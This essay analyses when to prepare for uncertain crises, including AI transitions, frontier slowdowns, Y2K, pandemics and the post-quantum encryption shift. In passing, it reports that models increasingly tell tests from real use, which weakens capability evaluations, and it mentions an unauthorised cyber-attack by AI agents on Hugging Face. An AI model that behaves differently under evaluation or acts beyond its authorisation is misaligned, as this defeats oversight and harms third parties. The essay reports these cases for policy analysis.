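On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" (quoted in Newsday), and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

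Anton Korinek, one of the four economists who organised the statement, supplied the second premise in the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, he said, but AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". (Korinek was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic.)

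The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* points out that the statement is conditional throughout and names no policies or dates. This made it easier for people with very different expectations to sign. One signatory, Daron Acemoglu, had estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. But the statement does not support the third premise, because nobody can compare the cost of an unnamed policy with the loss it would prevent.

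Even the first premise is less secure for jobs than for cyber-attacks. The Decoder reports on a Federal Reserve Board study which found that growth in American programming jobs nearly halved after ChatGPT's launch, leaving about 500,000 fewer jobs than expected. The researchers cautioned against counting these as lost jobs. Another study found that the trouble for programmers and writers began months before ChatGPT appeared, and the Yale Budget Lab has so far found no effect of AI on the labour market. Economists can name mass displacement as a possible crisis, but they don't yet agree on what its beginning would look like.

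The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, calls this problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report doesn't take a side or recommend a particular policy, so it is wrong to cite the dilemma only as an argument for early action.

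### Begin now or wait a year

The third premise leaves out how likely the crisis is and what a planner could learn by waiting. Suppose a crisis would cause a loss of 100, and a measure that costs 10 would halve it. Waiting a year adds a 20% chance that the crisis will arrive before the protection does, counting only cases in which the measure would have worked. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 20% × 50 = 10. There is also a 40% chance that the coming year's evidence will show the measure to be useless, in which case a planner who waited will not have spent the 10. The expected saving from waiting is therefore 40% × 10 = 4, which is less than the expected loss, so she should begin now.

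If the added risk is only 5%, waiting costs 2.5 and still saves 4, so she should wait. In general, beginning now is better when

*q* × *r* × *L* > *u* × *C*

where *q* is the risk added by waiting, *r* is the share of the loss *L* that preparation prevents, *u* is the chance that the year's evidence shows the measure to be useless, and *C* is its cost. With the numbers above, the two sides are equal when *q* is 8%.

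For a measure that takes two years, *q* is the chance that the crisis comes in the third year from now, which a measure started today would cover but one started next year would not. If the crisis is almost certain to come within two years, *q* is close to zero, because the measure will be late even if it starts today. The second premise therefore supports the conclusion only up to a point. When there is much too little time left, the planner needs a quicker and probably cruder measure instead.

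Real forecasts give a wide range of values for *q*. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives about a 10% chance that AI will transform the world within three years and 20% within five, which is roughly 5% a year between those dates. At that rate, the planner in the example should wait, because the loss is only ten times the cost of preparing. Starting now would be better if the loss were more than 16 times the cost. The experts on the LEAP panel gave AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which averages under 2% a year and raises the required ratio to nearly 50. Someone who expects slow change can therefore accept the argument for cheap measures against very large losses but reject it for expensive measures.

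The case for waiting comes from investment theory. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed that a firm may do better to postpone an investment that is already profitable. In their example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. The extra $173 is the *option value* of delay, which exists because the firm can't get its money back after building the factory.

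A planner who pays for a measure can't get the money back either, so waiting has an option value for her too. But the firm loses at most a year's sales by waiting, whereas the planner risks a loss much larger than the cost of preparing and perhaps just as permanent. The firm also knows that the price will be settled in a year, while Ord thinks uncertainty about AI is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. If a year's evidence has only a 10% chance of showing the measure to be useless, waiting saves 1 instead of 4, and even a 5% added risk is enough to justify starting now.

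The choice is easier if the planner can split the work. Suppose the first year consists of drafting and testing, which cost 2, and the other 8 goes on equipment that she doesn't have to buy until the second year. She can do the first year's work now and decide on the rest when the evidence comes in, without delaying the protection. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, counting both wasted spending and the extra losses from being late:

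| Choice | Waiting adds a 20% risk | Waiting adds a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Begin and commit to all of it | 4 | 4 |
| Wait a year | 10 | 2.5 |
| Do the first year's work, then decide | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Doing only the first stage is best in both columns, and it would also be best at a risk of 2%, where waiting costs 1. The argument for starting now is therefore much stronger for planning, testing and hiring than for buying equipment or passing permanent laws. It is weaker when the expensive part has to come first, as it might with a vaccine factory.

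### How early preparation can backfire

A planner who follows the 8% rule will usually seem to have raised a false alarm. When the added risk is exactly 8%, there is a 92% chance that the crisis will not arrive that year. If voters and ministers treat each year without a crisis as a mistake by the planner, they may ignore a later warning that turns out to be right.

Public forecasts of AI have already run into this difficulty. Ord notes that people tend to treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects this in 2027, because many outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. Warnings about jobs have also softened. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that he was "pretty sure" AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s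 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings, because Amodei had forecast AI's capabilities better than their impact.

Forecasters can limit the damage by publishing a probability instead of a year and by saying in advance what they would expect to see if they were wrong. This helps with specialists, but headlines have little room for an 80% interval. Planners can also rely less on alarm, since a bank can replace its voice check without frightening anyone.

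Preparing for the wrong event can do harm as well as waste money. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, RAND researcher Price (2026) warns that if employers and governments assume permanent automation is close, they may let training schemes collapse, and students won't spend years learning a trade they expect to disappear. Price recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. If hospitals had listened, they would now be short of radiologists, who take years to replace.

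Price's other example is COBOL, a programming language that had seemed obsolete for decades and that introductory courses rarely teach. When COVID-19 put 24 million Americans out of work, states had to call retired programmers back to keep essential unemployment benefit systems running, because those systems still used COBOL.

Harm of this kind can make waiting the better choice. In the first example, waiting added 10 to the expected loss and saved 4. If a measure that turns out to be useless also does damage worth more than 15, waiting saves more than 40% × 25 = 10, and the planner should wait even with the 20% added risk. So a large possible loss doesn't justify every early measure. A government takes little risk by funding extra training for workers who may lose their jobs, but closing the courses that train radiologists would be much harder to undo.

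Laws can do lasting damage too. *The closing window for AI governance*, by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reports that the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass while the technology kept changing, which supports starting early. But the researchers also think the Act may be premature and could lock institutions into rules that don't suit the AI that companies eventually build. The Act will be hard to amend. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, except that people can lose control over the law as well as the technology.

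One way to prepare before the date is certain is to start with rules that produce evidence and add stricter ones later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares slow political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, but his company did not ask for binding tests at first. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws while the risks were too unclear for precise regulation. In June 2026, it called for mandatory testing by outside experts and an agency with the power to block dangerous models.

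Anthropic's proposal would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company expects dangerous models to need less computing over time, so it wants the government to review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capability. A yearly review is a sensible way to avoid locking mistakes into law, but it depends on a legislature or agency that can keep up. Anthropic asked for binding tests only after one of its own models had disrupted cybersecurity, which suggests that adding rules as evidence accumulates can be slow.

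Politicians also have weak incentives to prepare. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared election results in American counties with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing beforehand, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. For floods and storms, that estimate is good evidence for the third premise. It can't be applied to AI transitions, which, unlike floods, don't recur often enough for researchers to measure what preparation achieves.

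AI may be a more favourable issue for politicians who want to prepare. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polls in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development, and 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly. But people give nothing up by telling a pollster they support safety rules, whereas Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted. Wiblin also notes that the president opposes binding regulation and can veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and each month spent seeking those votes would leave less time to prepare.

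### Plans that work for many dates

Some measures would be useful whenever the transition came. If the evidence could never show a measure to be useless, *u* is zero, waiting saves nothing, and a planner should begin even if the added risk is tiny. Replacing the bank's voice check nearly meets this condition, because criminals can already copy voices. Price's proposal for a reserve of people who can still do essential work by hand also nearly meets it. The reserve would help if AI replaced workers and then failed, or if the predicted automation never arrived. But almost any agency can describe its existing plans as useful on any date, so a planner should still ask what the measure would achieve if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

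Ord's advice is to plan for the whole range of dates at once. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to 100 years away, and he thinks that lasting disagreement among experts should leave everyone with a broad distribution. He illustrates the danger of planning for a single date with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo from earlier in 2026:

| When transformative AI arrives | Probability |
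|---|---|
| Current US presidential term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A government that prepared only for the most likely term would prepare for the wrong one about two times in three. Ord compares a minister who picks whichever plausible date suits him to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't.

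He recommends that governments and academics give early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify, because an early transition would find society least prepared. But he defends projects that take years. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. By the same reasoning, founding a research field or training students can still be worthwhile. Plans for later dates should rely less on today's companies, politicians and technology, since much of that will have changed.

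The 80% figure assumes that the work is equally valuable whenever it is finished. Ord acknowledges that direct work on AI safety may be worth more now because fewer people are doing it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that a five-to-ten-year project that looked best before considering AI would still be best about half the time. Kokotajlo's newer forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would leave much less room for such projects. Spreading effort across dates works better for a government, which can fund many projects, than for a person who has to choose one.

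### Waiting for a capability instead of a date

People who disagree about dates may still agree on what to do once a capability appears. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure once a stated capability is observed. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help. If the safeguards weren't ready, the developer would delay the model's release or further development. A sceptic who thinks the capability is decades away can make this commitment because she expects it to require very little of her.

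According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts remained voluntary. The commitments also depend on tests to detect when a model reaches a given capability threshold. These tests have become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a model could cross a threshold without anyone noticing.

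An if-then commitment still requires lead time. Suppose a company promises to protect its models against theft by the time they can do tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours, and the protection takes 24 months to build. If time horizons double every seven months, the company has to start building it when the horizon reaches about 15 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, it has to start at about an hour and a half. The best models have passed both points. The company can avoid this calculation by promising to stop until the protection is ready, but it has to keep that promise while its competitors carry on.

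Defenders who did not predict when a new capability would arrive can still prepare during what Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the delay before the capability becomes widely available. Once the capability exists, they only have to estimate how long others will take to catch up. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months overall and by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

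A bank that could replace its voice check in three months could finish within the buffer. A measure that takes 24 months would be 17 to 20 months late. Even if an agency had already finished the 15 months of drafting, hiring and purchasing that can be done without knowing the date, the remaining nine months of work would take longer than the buffer. For such a measure, the agency has to do nearly all the work before the capability appears.

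The measured lag is an average, so defenders may get more or less time than it suggests. They would get more if a developer told them about a capability months before releasing the model, and less if it released the model with weak safeguards, because criminals could use the closed model straight away. Theft could leave defenders with no time at all, and Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing models from American companies.

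### Slowing development to gain time

Every approach so far takes the pace of AI development as given. In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for slower development in an open letter. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, joined them two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies should slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His two main reasons, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, were AI's growing ability to develop better AI and an unauthorised cyber-attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

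Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI systems behave as intended. He proposed slowing development, not halting it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. His plan began with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by agreements among companies in democratic countries and then cooperation with other governments. In 2023 he had in effect waited for evidence, declining to sign a letter calling for a six-month pause because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious cyber-attacks. If there had been a pause then, researchers would have had less dangerous systems to study, but companies and governments would also have had less money at stake.

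On 30 November, Amodei proposed more specific rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He listed five principles for legislation, including a waiting period before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* puts the proposed period at 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which it may lengthen later. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

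Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 90 days, needs each one to build the next, and does no research while it waits. A milestone that was 18 months away would then move as follows:

| Waiting period | Time between generations | Milestone arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 months |
| 14 days | 104 days | 21 months |
| 60 days | 150 days | 30 months |
| 90 days | 180 days | 36 months |

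A measure that takes 24 months would be ready in time only with one of the two longer periods. A 90-day wait would halve the pace, which would roughly cancel the doubling that METR measured at Anthropic. These delays are upper limits because researchers would carry on with the previous model during the wait. The delay from a 14-day wait might be hardly noticeable.

The delay would also achieve little if other companies kept going, because a transition comes when the first company reaches it. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's first essay. Governments were less supportive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow down together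 may look like a cartel. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise companies on reducing that risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

Any agreement would need a way to check whether companies were complying. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its models predict text before further training, though this measure could miss progress from the later training. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the proposed audits and evaluators but doubts they would have much force, because a company could write a risk report that met the rules without revealing much. Other critics think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

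Amodei rejects stopping development entirely because he thinks authoritarian states might then build such AI first, and because he expects enormous benefits from it. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay, so slowing down is a poor fit for the third premise, which assumes that preparation requires little sacrifice. Unlike the other measures, though, slowing down gives more time to everyone who is preparing, including people whose work nobody has thought to fund. The extra time helps only if governments and others use it to prepare rather than to argue about the date.

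## Three crises foreseen outside AI: the year 2000 bug, pandemics and the replacement of encryption

Governments and firms have faced foreseeable crises before. They knew exactly when the year 2000 bug would take effect, but they did not know when the next pandemic would begin. They still disagree about when someone will be able to break the encryption that protects most of the internet.

| | Year 2000 bug | Pandemics | Encryption |
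|---|---|---|---|
| Threat known | By 1971 | From 1918 for influenza, 2003 for coronaviruses | From 1994 |
| Date | 1 January 2000 | Unknown | Disputed, perhaps the 2030s |
| Time to prepare | Up to nine years for a large agency | Years for stockpiles and vaccine research | 10 to 20 years |
| What people did | Repaired and tested software | Wrote influenza plans, held exercises, studied vaccines | Wrote new standards and began replacing the old ones |
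| What happened | Few serious failures | Millions of deaths, but a vaccine within a year | Not yet known |

### The year 2000 bug

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits. In 1999 a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1935 as 99 − 35 = 64. In 2000 it would get 00 − 35 = −35, and might stop their pension. The American programmer Bob Bemer had warned about this in print by 1971, but few people expected the software of the time to last until 2000.

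Although the date was certain, most organisations didn't start work until the mid-1990s. The US Social Security Administration started in 1989, and in December 1998 the government announced that the agency's payment system was ready. Organisations that started later often used a cruder repair called windowing, in which a program reads low numbers, such as 00 to 19, as the years 2000 to 2019. This was much faster than rewriting every date, but it only postponed the problem, and a few of the repaired programs failed in January 2020.

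Some failures from the year 2000 bug came early enough to serve as warnings. By 1997, the cash registers at a Michigan grocer were crashing whenever a customer paid with a card that expired in 2000. Engineers could also set a test computer's clock forward and see what broke.

In 1999 the US Department of Commerce estimated that American government and business would spend about $100 billion on the year 2000 bug between 1995 and 2001, or roughly 1% of one year's national output. Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived, and people have argued ever since about whether the spending prevented a disaster or the danger had been small all along.

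The best evidence of waste comes from countries and organisations that prepared little. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries such as Italy and Russia, which had spent far less than the United States or Australia, had no more trouble. The US State Department had been worried enough about Russia and three of its neighbours to let non-essential embassy staff leave before the new year. Small organisations in America also had little trouble. Only 28% of schools had their essential systems ready by September 1999, and an estimated 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing. On the first working day of 2000, the Small Business Administration took about 40 calls, none about a critical failure.

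Defenders of the spending reply that the unprepared benefited from others' repairs. Software companies sold the same products worldwide, so an Italian firm could install a version whose repairs American customers had already paid for. Russia also relied less on computers. Martyn Thomas, who led the accountancy firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, argued in a 2017 lecture that engineers had found and corrected many faults that would have done serious damage. He had seen the faults himself, though his firm earned money from the work.

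If the defenders are right, the experience of Italy and the small businesses shows only that local checking achieved little once the shared software was fixed, not what would have happened if nobody had fixed it. The comparison is still a strong argument against much of the spending, because a small firm could have waited and repaired whatever broke, as Quiggin thought more organisations should have done.

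Waiting for a system to fail before repairing it is riskier when nobody would notice the failure. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for several months in 2000 and gave 154 of them wrong results on their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. A till that crashes gets repaired the same day, but the hospital's computer kept producing results that looked normal. The sensible policy in 1999 was probably to repair shared software and any system that could do harm unnoticed, and to fix other systems only if they failed.

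### Plans for the wrong pandemic

Influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957 and 1968 had made it clear that another would come, and an outbreak of SARS in 2003 showed that a coronavirus could also spread between countries. Nobody could predict when the next pandemic would start, so governments wrote plans and rehearsed them.

The rehearsals exposed problems. In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, in which about 950 officials responded to a simulated influenza pandemic. The exercise's report concluded that the country's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, later reported that the government had fully dealt with only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons by June 2020. An American exercise in 2019, Crimson Contagion, simulated an influenza virus from China that killed 586,000 Americans. Officials ran short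 of masks and ventilators and were unsure which agency was in charge. COVID-19 arrived within months, before they could have fixed many of these problems.

The American national stockpile gave out about 85 million high-grade masks during the milder pandemic of 2009 and never fully replaced them. By the time COVID-19 arrived, officials had known about the shortage for a decade. They didn't need a forecast to restock, only money, but voters rarely reward spending on preparation.

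Because Britain had focused on influenza, it had also spent about £424 million stockpiling the drug Tamiflu, which does nothing against a coronavirus. The official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had thought too little about stopping a virus from spreading. In 2016, officials had rehearsed for an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and discussed quarantine, but the exercise had little influence on the main plan.

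High scores for preparedness also meant little. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scored countries on their plans and health systems, ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both had some of the highest Covid-19 death rates among rich countries in 2020.

South Korea did better after learning from a small crisis. An outbreak of MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, and the government changed the law so it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved the first commercial test for COVID-19 on 4 February 2020. The American regulator did not let laboratories use their own tests without prior approval until 29 February, by which time the virus was spreading undetected.

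### Research that worked without a forecast

The most successful preparation was research that wasn't aimed at a particular pandemic. After the SARS and MERS outbreaks, a few laboratories studied the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. The protein changes shape during entry, and a vaccine works best if it exposes the immune system to the earlier shape. In 2017 a team that included Jason McLellan and Barney Graham published a small change to the MERS spike that held it in that shape. Other researchers had spent decades learning to make vaccines from messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein and can be rewritten for a new virus in days.

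Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new virus in January 2020. Within days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health designed a vaccine that used the 2017 change. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, about nine weeks after the sequence appeared. In December, Britain authorised a vaccine by Pfizer and BioNTech based on the same methods. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps.

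This is a much larger example of the earlier advice to do in advance the parts of a project that don't depend on knowing the date. Researchers could do years of work without knowing when a pandemic would come or exactly which virus would cause it, which left eleven months of work once they knew both. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use, an average of 1.2 million a month. The estimate comes from a model and the benefit varied over the year, but it suggests that each month saved by the earlier research prevented a very large number of deaths. The vaccines still came too late for the 1.8 million people who, by official counts, died of COVID-19 in 2020.

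Suppose a stock of influenza drugs would halve the losses from an influenza pandemic but do nothing in any other, while general vaccine research would reduce the losses from any pandemic by 30%. At equal cost, the drugs are the better choice only if the chance that the next pandemic is influenza is above 60%. Specific measures are also ready on the first day, so a government may want some of each.

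General research has limits too. The new virus came from a family that scientists had already studied, and its spike was a good target for a vaccine, but forty years of work on HIV have not produced one. Graham had proposed studying one or two viruses from every family known to infect people, which would make success depend less on luck, but governments had funded only part of this work by 2020.

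### Mosca's inequality

When a browser connects to a bank, the two use *public-key cryptography* to agree on a secret key and to check the bank's identity with a digital signature. The most common systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one that large, but *Quantum Computing* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that most industry experts expect one eventually, possibly as soon as the 2030s, and that estimates vary widely.

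An attacker doesn't have to wait for the machine before stealing data. He can record encrypted messages now and read them once it exists. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, turned this into a simple test. If *x* is the number of years data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to replace the encryption and *z* the number of years until someone can break it, then it is already too late to protect everything when

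*x* + *y* > *z*

This is the lead-time condition with one more term. The last messages under the old encryption are sent in year *y* and must stay secret until year *x* + *y*. Any message sent this way after year *z* − *x* is exposed if someone records it.

Suppose replacement takes eight years and the encryption can be broken in 12:

| Data | Must stay secret for | *x* + *y* | What is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
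| Payment details | 3 years | 11 years | Nothing, with a year to spare |
| Health records | 10 years | 18 years | Records sent from year 2 to year 8 |
| Diplomatic messages | 25 years | 33 years | Everything sent from 13 years ago to year 8 |

Replacing the encryption is still useful when it is "too late" in this sense. If the hospital finished in five years instead of eight, it would expose three years of records instead of six. No upgrade can protect the diplomats' messages that a foreign government has already recorded, but each month sooner that the upgrade is finished would protect a month of new ones.

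Signatures are different because an attacker gains nothing until they can forge one. For signatures, *x* is zero, and the owner has until year *z* to replace them. The exception is equipment that can't switch to a new kind of signature. If a satellite relies on an old kind to check new software, the owner may have to replace the satellite. For this reason, the US National Security Agency (NSA) gives priority to the signatures that protect built-in software, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

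### A slow replacement and a moving date

In December 2016, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards, invited proposals for *post-quantum* methods, designed to withstand quantum computers. It received 82 and spent years inviting cryptographers to attack them. The process was slow but worthwhile, since researchers broke two well-regarded candidates in 2022, one of them a finalist. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024.

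Installing them takes longer than writing them did. NIST estimates that installation could take 10 to 20 years across all the technology in use, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Some of the experts GAO cites expect a code-breaking quantum computer within 10 to 20 years. If both take 15 years, *y* equals *z*, which leaves no margin for data that must stay secret for any length of time.

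In October 2026 NIST set a timetable that discourages the old methods after 2030 and forbids them under its standards after 2035. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that the 2030 date applies to RSA and elliptic-curve systems at every approved key size, so using longer keys won't extend the deadline. The most important federal systems must replace their key-agreement methods by the end of 2030 and their signature methods by the end of 2031. Replacing key agreement first fits Mosca's inequality, because recorded messages are already at risk.

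GAO examined 24 federal agencies and found that none had completed the basic preparations. Only one had a full list of its important systems that used vulnerable encryption, and 18 lacked the expertise to make one, according to MeriTalk's *GAO: Federal Agencies Haven’t Fully Prepared for PQC Transition*. The government estimated that replacing the priority systems would cost $7.1 billion, but the agencies admitted that their figures were not fully accurate. GAO first reported these findings privately in September 2025, so some agencies may have made progress since.

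Meanwhile, estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break encryption have fallen steeply. Its basic units, qubits, make frequent errors, so it needs many qubits to calculate reliably. In 2012 researchers thought that breaking a common form of RSA would take about a billion qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney reduced it to under a million in 2025. The estimate therefore fell about a thousandfold in 13 years, halving about every 16 months.

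The forecast date therefore moves earlier even if engineers build machines no faster. As an illustration, suppose the best machine has 1,000 suitable qubits and the number doubles every two years. Reaching the million now required would take about ten doublings, or 20 years. If the requirement also keeps halving every 16 months, the machine will meet it in about eight years. The requirement can't keep falling forever, and qubit quality matters as well as number. But a planner who tracks the hardware and not the theory will expect too much lead time.

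### The warnings of December 2026

The encryption date became even less certain on 2 December 2026, when the NSA published a joint statement with the White House's cyber director and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They announced that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They judged that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to this cryptography, but called for faster upgrades. The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

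Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's guidance the same day, urging organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible". In the text reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), they do not mention the discoveries or give any other reason for urgency.

Some news coverage linked the warnings to four papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new encryption standards. Anthropic reported that unreleased Claude models had found the results. It said the results posed no practical threat but slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice both standards use. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers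 agreed that the main result fell far short of breaking either standard.

The papers are unlikely to be the main reason for the warnings. A possible weakness in the new standards would be an odd reason to adopt them sooner, and the agencies referred to encryption already in use. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) also distinguishes the published papers from the discoveries that companies disclosed privately.

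Almost everything about the private discoveries is unconfirmed. As of 4 December, the government had not named the systems affected or explained whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Soghoian collects unconfirmed statements from specialists. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve systems were affected. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that a widely used elliptic curve was "broken", but pointed out that to cryptographers this can mean that an attack is faster than it should be, though still impractical. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked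 modern encryption.

NIST (2026) added little the next day. It said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's published research, and that it wanted to re-examine how long the older methods would stay secure. NIST also promised a faster timetable only five weeks after publishing the previous one.

Mosca's *z* covers any way of breaking the encryption, but planners had mostly tracked the number of qubits in quantum computers. As an invented example, if there is a 20% chance that a quantum computer can break it by 2035 and an independent 10% chance that new mathematics can, the chance that at least one can is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. The chance of a mathematical break is especially hard to estimate, because a discovery can come without the visible progress that precedes a large quantum computer, and a company may keep it secret.

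Organisations that had already started replacing their encryption were better placed, even though they had prepared for a different cause. Cloudflare began in 2016 because of quantum computers. By December 2026, 73% of browser connections to its network used post-quantum encryption, though they still relied on older signatures to identify websites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech giants urge encryption upgrade as AI advances*. The company moved its completion date from 2029 to 2027. In a statement quoted in *Big Tech's encryption alarm spurs reset calls amid rising AI security risks* (Das, 2026), it described AI-accelerated research as a second reason to upgrade and a reason to go faster.

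Rushing is also risky for those who haven't started. Soghoian fears that a hurried upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that went into the one before 2000, could knock important systems offline. He also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence of this, but if it is true, the government had a warning and did not share it with the people who needed to prepare.

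### What made preparation work

Testing was useful only when someone had to act on the results. Before 2000, engineers could show a manager which program would fail, and the manager had a deadline that nobody could postpone. Exercise Cygnus exposed weaknesses just as clearly, but with no deadline, ministers put off fixing them.

The fixed date mattered so much for the year 2000 bug because thousands of organisations had to act. Vaccine researchers didn't need a fixed date, since a few laboratories with steady funding could do the work alone. Replacing encryption also requires thousands of organisations to act, but it has no natural deadline, so governments have had to set their own. These deadlines give suppliers a reason to build new products and buyers a reason to ask for them, but they are weaker than a natural deadline because governments can postpone them.

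Preparation also worked better when it didn't depend on one version of the crisis. The coronavirus research helped against a virus nobody had seen, while the Tamiflu stockpile was useless against it. Post-quantum encryption should help whether quantum computers or new mathematics breaks the old methods, provided the new ones are secure. Since they may not be, cryptographers recommend designing systems so that their owners can replace the encryption again without rebuilding everything else.

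The bank with the voice check has most of these advantages. It can test the check against the latest voice-copying programs, replace it without waiting for other banks, and choose a replacement that works however good the copies become. It lacks only a deadline, which its directors could set. A government preparing for mass job losses has a much harder task. It can't test a retraining scheme on a labour market that doesn't exist yet, and the scheme will work only if thousands of employers hire the people who complete it.

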